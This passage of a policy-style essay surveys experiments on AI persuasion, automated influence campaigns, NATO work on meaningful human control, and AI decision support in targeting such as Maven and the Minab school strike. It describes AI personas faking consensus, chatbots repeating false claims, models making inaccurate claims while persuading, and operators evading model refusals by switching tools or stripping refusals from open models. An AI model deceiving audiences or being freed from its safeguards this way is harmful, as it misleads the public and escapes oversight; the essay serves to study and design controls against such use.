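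The evidence is mixed on whether personal information makes AI more persuasive, which matters for military programs that choose their own targets. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, sex, education and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without that information, it did no better than a person. Hackenburg found only a small effect in far larger samples, so I would not base a policy on the assumption that profiling makes a message much more persuasive.

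*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested AI persuasion on voters during real election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger effect is about four times that measured for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

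The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. Opposition voters in both countries moved by about 10 points. The effect was smaller among Americans, who had probably already heard most of the arguments about Trump. The models relied mainly on facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when the researchers barred them from using facts. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

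A surrender campaign needs people to act, not just change their opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, by Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues (2026), tested whether conversations with a model lead people to act, with almost 15,000 participants. The conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by nearly 20 percentage points. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most action, and supplying information, which had worked so well on attitudes, gave no clear advantage. An army therefore could not safely predict from opinion studies what its program would get people to do.

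### From a paid chat to a message people can ignore

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. They read what the model wrote and answered it, usually without distraction. Lin and colleagues also told their participants that they were talking to an AI. Someone who receives an unexpected message from a stranger can delete it without finishing it, and in a war may suspect that the enemy sent it.

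In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) treat persuasion as two steps, getting people to receive a message and getting them to accept it. After including the cost of reaching people, they estimate that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuades, against about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. They add that ordinary methods are currently much easier to expand.

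How many people a program persuades depends heavily on how many start a conversation with it. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 6,000 relatives the program writes to, or 300 people, read the message and start a conversation. If the petition result carried over, about 60 more of them would do what the program asked than would have done so anyway. That is 1 per cent of the people it contacted. The result probably would not carry over, because urging a son to desert is far more dangerous than signing a petition. But a mother who fears for her son has more reason to read the message than a survey participant has to read about tax policy. No ethics board would allow an experiment to measure the real effect.

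Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion in more natural conditions. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. A draft paper reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, but the researchers dropped plans to publish it after the forum's moderators objected. The users were not told that they were reading AI text, which removes one weakness of the laboratory studies, but they had asked for counterarguments, which few targets of military propaganda do.

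A campaign can also reach people through chatbots they already use. In October 2026 a fake video accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from it. People who ask a chatbot a question want to read the answer, so they are much less likely to ignore a false claim that appears there.

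Belief may be the wrong measure of a campaign's success. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, introduce a Clemson University study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spreads invented stories about Ukraine's president. The researchers tracked the stories through social media and into Google searches because they think Russia now mostly tries to change what people talk about. A story can do this even if most people who search for it conclude that it is false.

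### Coordinated personas and unknown effects

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of a more capable kind of campaign in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a policy article in Science. They use "swarm" to mean a group of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. They worry most about false consensus. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a thousand personas that agree with each other could shift a community's views even if none of them makes a good argument.

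The article is a forecast, but operators have already used most of the capabilities it describes. The service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 gave its personas lasting identities, and the MEK-linked network gave its agents memory. The Iranian and Chinese agents opened and ran accounts by themselves. There is no publicly known case in which someone combined all of these capabilities, avoided detection and demonstrably changed a real community's opinions.

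In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. This is compatible with Schroeder and colleagues' account of what swarms could do, because DiResta is concerned with what anyone has shown. A campaign's effect will be hard to measure because researchers would need a comparable population that it did not reach, and they usually learn of a campaign only after it has spread or a platform has deleted it. Even then, a change in opinion might have come from the news, the war itself or ordinary people who agreed with the propaganda.

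That uncertainty supports an objection to any new rules. If automated campaigns mostly fail, an army might reasonably ask why its officers should spend time controlling them. But a campaign that mostly fails can still seriously harm a few people. Almost everyone may ignore a false offer of safe passage, but one mother may believe it and drive to the crossing. A leak from the operators who profiled Iranians by arrest history could have endangered those people even if no message persuaded anyone.

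### What a person can miss by reading messages

An officer who reads a threat to torture prisoners should recognise it as unlawful and stop it. But the disclosed campaigns and the experiments suggest that much of the harm from automated persuasion may come from its scale and the way it adapts, which a person could miss even after reading every message.

A reader of one article on the French agency's fake news sites would have seen a slanted but ordinary news story. The deception was that about 70 apparently independent newsrooms belonged to one operator, which sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The sites gave the network away partly by publishing almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the same approach to detection, in which Meta removes networks for coordinated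 deception about who is behind them, whatever they post. An officer who approves posts one at a time would have as much trouble seeing the whole campaign as an outside reader does.

Adaptation creates a different problem, because a program can change its behaviour without new orders, as when the surrender campaign drifted from promises of decent treatment to appeals to fear. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that accuracy could slip in the same way, even if the officer had ordered the program to use only true statements. His choice of what to measure would then have shaped the campaign more than his approval of any single letter.

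Commercial models currently provide a partial outside check. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, and Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants so that security forces would act against them. But the Chinese campaign apparently went ahead with other tools, and the Russian operator switched to anonymous sources. An army that runs an open model on its own computers can remove the refusals, and it has no account for a company to suspend.

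Its own officers would have to supply the control. They would need authority over the campaign's aim, its measure of success, how many people it contacts and what it may change without asking, as well as over individual messages that carry a particular risk. People can make these few decisions carefully, but they can't read 6,000 letters with the same care. Designing a system that leaves these decisions to people is a separate problem.

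## Applying meaningful human control to information operations

NATO researchers have looked for ways to leave such decisions to people while software does the monitoring and writing. In October 2024 the alliance's Science and Technology Organization (STO) held a symposium in Amsterdam called "Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare", or HFM-377. It is the most direct attempt so far to extend meaningful human control from weapons to persuasion. The symposium endorsed meaningful human control without defining it, so anyone applying it has to turn to an older philosophical theory and to the designs that individual speakers proposed.

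### What the symposium concluded

The symposium had 180 participants from 28 countries, according to the executive summary of NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*. The keynote speakers were a rear admiral from US Naval Forces Europe and Africa and Carl Miller, who founded a centre for social media analysis at the think tank Demos. Of the 28 talks in NATO STO's programme, only about ten dealt with influence or disinformation, judging by their titles, and nearly all of those were about defending against someone else's campaign. Most of the rest covered subjects such as supervising several drones or coordinating teams of soldiers and machines. The symposium therefore paid little attention to how a NATO army should control its own persuasion programs.

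The summary recommends keeping human judgement central to military operations. It also recommends that forces test AI systems repeatedly in the settings where they will use them, and that users, engineers and scientists work together from the start. It advises governments to treat access to social media data as a security matter, because they need the data to detect influence operations.

But the summary names no decision that a person must make. It calls for "robust evaluation metrics" for meaningful human control, which suggests that the participants had no agreed way to tell whether a system was under such control. The vocabulary also varied. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a symposium paper on research that the British defence ministry sponsored, uses "involvement" rather than "control" in its title.

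The summary also recommends a proactive approach in which the effects of influence operations "take precedence over the truthfulness of information". This could mean that defenders should judge a hostile campaign by its effects, since true stories can also mislead. It could also mean that NATO's own messages need not be true. A standard for human control would have to resolve this ambiguity, because the answer determines whether an officer must check a message's facts before approving it.

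### Tracking and tracing

The theory that many researchers use comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018). They first observe that someone can be in the loop and still control nothing important, like an operator who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on. They then adapt Fischer and Ravizza's philosophical account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account to processes that run partly through machines, which gives two necessary conditions for control.

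*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if either were different. One example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf photographs. Its answers were right for a reason no one had intended, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

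*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the programmers know a system's limits but assume that the commander will answer for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software. Neither the programmers nor the commander would meet the condition.

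Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a person can exercise control from a distance and in advance, without approving each attack shortly before it happens. But they do not think following NATO's targeting procedures is enough, because a commander can follow a procedure without understanding the weapon.

Their conditions do not ensure that a system is used well. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and a ministry could likewise have full control of a program it uses to lie to its own citizens. The theory also does not specify whose reasons a system should track. Humanitarian law supplies many of the relevant reasons for a missile, such as the duty to spare civilians, but far fewer for persuasion, so "relevant reasons" could mean whatever the officer in charge wants.

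Fischer and Ravizza hold that people who act under psychological manipulation or subliminal persuasion lack control over what they do. An influence program could therefore meet both conditions for its officer while taking control away from its readers, a problem that weapons do not raise. At the symposium, Kox, van Riemsdijk and Kerstholt (2024) warned in *From Exploitation to Augmentation* that micro-targeting can manipulate people into choices that conflict with their true values. Protecting readers would require a separate rule, such as a ban on hiding who sent a message, though humanitarian law permits that kind of deception against enemy troops.

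### A program that answers hostile posts

A defence ministry might run a program that searches social media for hostile posts, drafts replies and publishes them. *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare*, a symposium paper (van Diggelen, Aidman et al., 2025), describes an incident that would test such a program. On 13 April 2024 a man killed six people at a shopping centre in Sydney. Accounts with a history of anti-Semitic or pro-Kremlin posts then named an innocent university student as the attacker, and a television news outlet repeated the name. The online accusations lasted about 14 hours. The student's name was mentioned 72,000 times, many by people trying to correct the story.

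To track the ministry's reasons, the program has to flag posts that accuse the student and no others. If it had learned to flag any fast-spreading post that contained his name, it would have caught many accusations, but also posts defending him, including his father's denial on X. An engineer could check for this by rewriting accusations as denials, changing nothing else, and counting how often the program's verdict changes. These counts would be a start on the metrics that the symposium asked for.

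The ministry is acting because a foreign power may be manipulating the public. Citizens who trusted the television report repeated the same accusation in good faith, and some account holders later apologised and deleted their posts. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026) warns that AI-driven accounts now blend into real conversations, so posting behaviour is becoming a less reliable way to tell a hostile account from a misled citizen. A program that treats such a citizen as a foreign agent may be following its settings exactly and still fail to track the ministry's reason for acting.

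**Writing and publishing the replies.** Until the police identified the attacker, a truthful reply could include little more than the fact that he was still unidentified. A language model might add a name, and accuse someone else. Even an accurate reply can do harm by showing the student's name to people who had not seen the rumour. Van Diggelen and colleagues also note that corrections sometimes reinforce the false belief. If the officer wants to protect the student, a few replies may be best, but a program told to maximise views will keep posting. Once the police name the attacker, the program also has to discard every waiting draft that describes him as unidentified.

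Tracing requires one person who knows enough about both the program and public communication to foresee the likely mistakes, and who expects to answer for them. An engineer may know that the program misreads sarcasm, or makes more mistakes in Arabic than in English. A press officer knows what the ministry may lawfully say and how people in a grieving city will take it. A practical test is whether the ministry could send someone to the student's family to explain why the program posted what it did. That person would need records of what the program flagged and why. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers have a duty to make such checks possible, so missing records would be the designers' failure as well as the officer's.

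### Which decisions the proposed designs leave to people

Van Diggelen and colleagues based their proposals partly on workshops with ten experts in Adelaide in May 2024. They describe attackers and defenders as competing teams of people and AI, list each team's tasks, and rate the moral risk of each. They rate the attackers' use of psychological manipulation as "extreme", the highest category. Detecting hostile content, banning users and removing posts are "high" risk, because mistakes may fall more heavily on minorities. Slowing a post's spread, offering an alternative account, rewarding good behaviour and educating users are "medium" risk. They advise defenders to rely on the medium-risk measures where possible and to ban or delete only when necessary.

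Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to keep control of AI decisions that affect human values, and describe two ways to do this. In one, the AI prepares information and recommendations for a person who decides, with explanations meant to make that person think critically and not just agree. In the other, people and machines divide the work and change the division as circumstances change. The researchers do not assign particular decisions to people, and nearly every decision to reply to a citizen affects someone's values. A ministry could therefore adopt their principle and still not know whether an officer has to approve the replies in Sydney.

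They are more specific about who should be in charge, a question that most discussions of weapons leave to the chain of command. The people who hold this power must be acceptable to the social media users they hold it over. Control could therefore go to an institution that answers to an elected government or to leaders of online communities, or users could help shape how the AI behaves. This makes sense for a defence aimed at a country's own citizens. It would not work for a surrender campaign, because the enemy's soldiers and their families would not accept the officer who runs it.

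Van Diggelen and colleagues rate a retaliatory influence attack as "high" risk rather than "extreme" because its purpose would be to deter the enemy, though they admit that this is controversial. That purpose may help to justify the attack, but it doesn't reduce the risk, because a civilian who receives a manipulative message suffers the same harm whichever side started the exchange.

They also argue that doing without AI defences would be "far more dire", because it would give the enemy unrestricted access to people's minds. That seems too strong, since most of the automated campaigns that investigators have traced reached few real readers. Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum on constitutional law, places NATO's warnings about cognitive threats amid "general hype surrounding generative AI". A ministry can also defend itself by having people write the replies, though this is slower.

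*Human-AI Collaboration in Cognitive Warfare* (Kosack and Krüger, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a narrower and more precise design: a warning system for disinformation campaigns, which has not yet been built. Software finds suspicious items and collects details such as the location and age of the accounts, without supervision. It then looks for patterns that suggest an organised campaign. People can redirect this search towards neglected regions or topics, and only a person can decide that a campaign is under way. The system then sends the alert automatically, and officials outside the system choose the response.

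Kosack and Krüger justify this arrangement mainly on security grounds and treat moral responsibility as more of a by-product. An enemy who learns which patterns trigger an alert could flood the system with decoy campaigns that persuade no one but destroy trust in the warnings. Software tuned to watch known adversaries may also miss a campaign from an unexpected source. A well-informed person can notice that a supposed campaign is too careless to be real, or that an election has changed what matters. This argument should appeal to armed forces that regard human control as a burden, because it means that control helps keep the system working.

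But decoys could overwhelm the operators too. If generative AI makes fake campaigns easy to produce, operators will have more alerts to judge and less time for each. Kosack and Krüger recognise that operators short of time may "rubber-stamp" the results. They want experts who receive daily updates on politics and know the system's weaknesses, but few ministries will have many such people.

Their design also has a gap near the beginning. They suggest that the software could forward flagged items to social media companies for early deletion, before anyone at the ministry has decided that a campaign exists. A citizen could then lose a post because of an unsupervised judgement, even though the system reserves the main decision for a person. Their design also does not cover drafting and publishing replies, the hardest part of the Sydney example to control.

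### Counterparts to the limits on weapons

The Geneva text includes measures that restrict a weapon's area, duration, targets and number of engagements. These measures have rough counterparts for a program that sends messages.

| Limit on a weapon | Counterpart for messages | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Audience, by platform, language, place or list of recipients | Readers forward messages to people outside the audience |
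| Duration | End date for sending | Posts and screenshots keep circulating |
| Type of target | Permitted topics and kinds of recipient | A conversation can drift, and the program may guess wrongly who someone is |
| Number of engagements | Maximum number of messages and of people contacted | One message may reach nobody or millions |
| Deactivation | A switch that stops sending and clears the queue | Nobody can make people forget what they have read |

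These counterparts are worth having because an officer can set them in a few minutes, engineers can enforce most of them with ordinary software, and an investigator can later check whether the program stayed within them.

But they limit what the program does much better than they limit its effects, and the harm can keep growing after the program stops sending on time. Designers can estimate how far a missile's fragments will travel, but a false accusation can start on a few small accounts and reach a television audience by morning, as it did in Sydney, where large numbers of corrections failed to stop it quickly. If the ministry's own program had posted the wrong name, journalists would have had more reason to believe it.

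A sender can sometimes repair the damage done by a message, whereas no one can reverse a death. For example, a ministry that has named the wrong man can withdraw the claim and apologise. The limits should therefore include a duty to correct, with a record of who received each message so that the correction can reach them. This duty would suit a ministry that replies openly under its own name. An army that deceives an enemy would refuse to issue corrections, unless the false message endangers civilians whom it has to take care to spare.

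Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people can also gain control by changing a machine's surroundings, for example by giving automated cars separate lanes. For persuasion, the closest equivalent may be an official, labelled account, because its readers know who is speaking and the program never has to pose as an ordinary person. Van Diggelen and colleagues likewise want defenders to be completely open about their identity and intent when they educate users.

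### Approving each message or the campaign's limits

Having people approve every message can be practical, at least for public replies. Suppose the ministry's program had drafted an answer to one in twenty of the 72,000 mentions, or 3,600 replies. Reading them at two minutes each would take 120 hours, so nine people could finish within the 14 hours that the accusations ran. It would be even less work for one person to check a single statement carefully and let the program post it 3,600 times. The statement would be somewhat less persuasive, since experiments have found conversation more effective than fixed text, but a correction may not need to be very persuasive.

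Human control is harder to apply to private conversations, because people expect an answer within seconds or minutes. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that adding a person guarantees little when a system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

Even careful approval would miss harm that appears only across many messages, as with the French agency's fake news sites. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that manages a research leader's correspondence. The research leader cares a great deal about supervising students. The program has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The ministry's program could similarly post only accurate replies but direct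 most of them at one minority, because the detector mistakes that group's slang for hostility.

Baum and colleagues therefore want people to do more of their work before and after the program acts. Beforehand, the person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda. For the Sydney case it might contain:

- *purposes*: correct false claims about who carried out the attack;
- *boundaries*: reply only from the ministry's labelled account, only to public posts, and never name a suspect before the police do;
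- *considerations* for cases the rules do not settle: the student's safety matters more than speed;
- *triggers* for handing a case to a person: a threat of violence, a new police statement, or an unusual share of replies going to one community.

Afterwards, the person reviews what the program did as a whole and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues see this as a way to satisfy the tracking condition for lasting commitments, which no single message reveals. They also hold the person in charge morally answerable for the results, even if that person was not at fault, because he or she had the chance to take precautions. This would counter an officer's incentive, under the rules on perfidy and terror, not to read the messages. But no court could convict the officer on the basis of moral answerability.

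Kosack and Krüger would probably not accept the agenda as sufficient on its own, because they think someone who decides only when and how to use an AI system lacks meaningful control. Baum and colleagues ask for much more than that decision, and their triggers bring a person back while the program is running. Still, Kosack and Krüger's objection has force whenever a commander signs an agenda that someone else wrote, because people can rubber-stamp limits as easily as messages.

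Approving the limits seems enough for labelled public replies that draw on facts a person has checked, because mistakes there are visible and the ministry can correct them. When a single message can get someone killed, that message needs its own approval. This includes messages that offer safe passage, ask someone to travel or accuse a named person, and there may be few enough of these to read properly.

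Someone or something still has to pick out those messages. If a language model does the sorting, whatever led it to invent a crossing may also lead it to pass that crossing as routine. A cruder filter would be safer. It could hold back every message to a private person that mentions a place and a time, though this would stop many harmless messages and slow the campaign. Baum and colleagues concede that an agenda is only a statement of intent if no mechanism can make the program follow it. An army that cannot build even this filter should therefore not let the program write to soldiers' families unsupervised.

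## Machine-gathered intelligence that leads to strikes

An unarmed surveillance drone can contribute to a death more directly than a message can, because someone may fire a missile at whatever the drone detects, while a message harms people only through what its readers believe or do. Armed forces increasingly feed sensor data into decision-support systems that suggest targets. Because a person must approve each strike, these systems fall outside the Geneva definition, and the American directive may not cover them either.

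The most serious public case occurred on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran, when missiles hit a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab. American forces were choosing targets that day with the help of Maven, a decision-support system.

### What is known about Maven and Minab

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) explains that Maven began as a Pentagon project and has two main parts. Computer-vision programs, trained on drone footage and other aerial images, detect people and vehicles. The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines data from drones, radar, satellites and text in one display. Other armies want it too. Poland agreed in November 2026 to pay about $300 million for five years' access, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026).

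O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The school was hit on the first day. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed there and at an adjacent pharmacy, most of them children. Iranian state media gave the highest count, 182. By June the United States had conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guards base.

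Within two weeks, a military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible, two officials told The Intercept for *Pentagon Report* (2026). Officials also told reporters that the targeting data was out of date. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post, some intelligence on Iranian targets was several years old, and officials had added hundreds of locations to potential target lists shortly before the war. The school's site may have been listed when it was still part of the neighbouring military complex, but this is speculation.

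According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts about old intelligence. They said that, for the sake of "expediency", the military ignored repeated warnings to verify it again.

The evidence about AI is weaker. O'Connor cites press reports in which officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining in March whether AI models or data-processing programs had caused the mistake. It also reported that Anthropic's model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school's site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final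 Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Palantir replies that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, told a conference in October that he believes a person made the final decision. He did not take part in the operation, so his belief is better evidence of normal procedure than of what happened that morning.

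The Pentagon could resolve much of this by publishing the findings of its formal investigation. It opened the investigation in March, and lawmakers demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. O'Connor found that they were still unpublished on 26 November. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and heise online's *UN* (2026) reports that the UN blamed outdated target data.

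Old data is therefore a much better supported cause than a software fault. Maven might have generated a new recommendation from an old record, or it might only have displayed a target that analysts chose years earlier. It is also possible that all the software worked as intended, but the campaign moved too fast for anyone to check again. If CNN's sources are right that people ignored a computer's warnings, it is harder to blame over-reliance on AI.

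### From sensor to strike

An invented case shows how a collection system can settle the outcome before anyone decides.

1. *Collection.* A drone that plans its own route spends six hours over a naval base and four minutes over a walled building next door.
2. *Fusion.* Software matches the drone's pictures with an eight-year-old report that the building houses sailors, and with a later report that merely copied the first. It labels the building a barracks, with three sources.
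3. *Nomination.* Another program ranks the barracks fortieth among the day's targets and proposes a missile.
4. *Approval.* An officer sees the coordinates, the label, a picture of a roof and the words "three sources", and approves.
5. *Strike.* The missile crew receives the coordinates. The building has been a school for seven years.

An officer made the only decision to use force here, but could only accept or reject a target presented as a barracks. The possibility that the building was a school was no longer being considered by then, because the drone had spent little time observing it and the software had counted a copied report as confirmation.

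In *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016), Tim McFarland, a specialist in the law of military technology, argued that the systems that raise legal difficulties are those programmed to "make decisions" that the law regulates. Control of those decisions then passes from the people who traditionally made them to those who develop and deploy the system. This argument applies whether or not the system carries a weapon. In the invented case, the engineer who wrote the rule for counting sources did more than the officer to decide whether the building would be struck.

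A strike in Syria in 2019 came close to this pattern. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians.

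If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but nobody found out who was in it. The commander had a real decision to make, but the detection had already drawn attention to one car on a dark road beside a raid, where almost anything would look like a threat.

The public learned of Maven's part in the strike only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The Pentagon still keeps secret how many other strikes the software supported. Shabibi reported that civilian harm in Somalia rose after American forces introduced Maven there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. But outsiders don't know which strikes used Maven, so they can't tell whether the software caused the increase.

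### The freedom to collect and the duty to verify

The law treats the first step of the chain, collection, very differently from the last, the strike. Article 24 of the Hague Regulations of 1907 permits ruses and "measures necessary for obtaining information about the enemy and the country". It does not require a person to choose what a sensor watches, or limit how long an army may keep the data. The article leaves collection largely unrestricted, even when a machine does it and whether or not a strike follows, though other rules forbid some methods, such as coercing prisoners.

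By contrast, Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt whether a school is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it is not. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but the ICRC's study of customary law includes the duty to verify among the rules that bind every state. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones.

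That duty may already imply control over collection, because an officer cannot judge whether a target has been properly checked without knowing how old the evidence is. A strict reading would exclude collection, since the duty binds people who plan or decide upon attacks, and the analyst who photographed a building eight years ago did neither. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the reported use of outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

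An older authority supports extending the duty back to intelligence collection. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN tribunal. Its *Final Report to the Prosecutor* states that a commander must "set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and make forces use available technical means to identify targets properly, though it leaves commanders some discretion over which resources to use.

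The same committee examined the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. American intelligence officers had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav supply agency, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. The committee thought that the aircrew should not be held responsible, because they had been given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to prosecute senior leaders, because another agency had misinformed them. This happened without AI, but a system that fuses more data from more agencies has more points where such errors can enter.

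The most convincing reading is that the duty to verify covers collection indirectly. The person who approves a strike must be able to learn where the information came from and when it was collected, and to get a fresh look if one is feasible, but a person need not direct every drone. McFarland derives a similar minimum for autonomous weapons in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, arguing that personnel must be able to intervene enough to meet the legal obligations they normally bear. For the officer with the supposed barracks, that would include the power to send the drone back over the building.

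Armies could make this duty much more specific. Each entry on a target list could show the date of its latest image and the number of independent sources. An entry could also expire, so that nobody could approve it until someone had rechecked it. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, expiry would be safer than a warning, because hurried staff can ignore a warning.

The time limit would have to depend on the target. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, but the sensor is usually observing the launcher directly. A building's use may change, but an attacker who has spent weeks preparing for war can normally obtain a new picture of it. Enforcing the limit on the first day of a war might still remove hundreds of targets from the list, and commanders would object that the enemy could use the delay to move weapons.

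Fixed limits also have a drawback. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI is making the law of targeting more mechanical and objective. An officer who sees that a picture is only two days old may stop asking whether it shows enough, even though a recent photograph of a school's roof does not show what is inside.

### Automation bias and time pressure

Even good data helps little if automation bias leads the officer to accept the software's conclusion without checking it. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. Such rates vary with the task, so trained officers may not approve bad targets at the same rate.

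Broader evidence also shows that adding a person to a system does not reliably remove the system's mistakes. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision.

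Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The findings support training, but also suggest that a short introductory course could increase overreliance. Neither work tested officers approving real strikes, which would be very hard to study, so the size of the effect in war remains uncertain.

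Time pressure should strengthen the bias. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow analysis. Under a deadline, people tend to accept their first, automatic answer. A proposed target is already on the screen, while reasons against it take effort to find, so later judgements stay close to the proposal.

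Officers may also defer to the software to protect their careers. They can blame it if they accept a bad recommendation, but will probably take the blame personally if they override it and turn out to be wrong.

Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish situations where time is naturally short from those where commanders make it short. A nuclear missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, and commanders can't change that. Software might detect the launch sooner, but people would have to check the detection because a false alarm could be disastrous, and checking could take up the time saved.

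Their example of commanders creating pressure is Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza, which anonymous sources described to +972 Magazine and Local Call. The sources said that automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source said they spent about 20 seconds on each person the software marked, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The software was reportedly wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants.

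One person spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 100 targets in 33 minutes. Spending an hour on each would take 100 hours, or about 13 people working an eight-hour shift each. A large army can find 13 people, so if the sources are right, the short review time was largely a choice. That matters legally because the duty to verify targets requires doing everything feasible.

The Iranian campaign does not fit this picture exactly. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but officials had been developing potential targets for years, so they did not have to examine each one in that time. Preparing in advance gives people more time to check targets, but the information can go out of date before the attack. The time pressure then shifts to the final check, when all the old entries need to be reviewed again at once.

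### The extended control problem

Amoroso and colleagues call this the *extended* problem of meaningful human control, because it arises even though a person remains in the loop. They start from the ICRC's demand that users of autonomous weapons be able to judge whether a weapon is limited to lawful targets, and to intervene. For decision-support systems they propose that people must be able to:

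- assess whether the system's reading of the data is true;
- form a considered, informed judgement about its advice;
- evaluate the likely effects of acting on it;
- filter what the system gives them.

The officer in the example of the supposed barracks probably does not meet the first condition, because nothing on the screen shows that one report copied another. More time would not have helped without access to the reports themselves.

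Amoroso and colleagues want to meet the conditions with interfaces that slow people down at high-stakes decisions, clearly assigned responsibility from design to use, and training in scepticism as well as procedure. They would prefer a binding treaty but expect geopolitical rivalry to obstruct one, so they would instead put the rules into national doctrine and military manuals.

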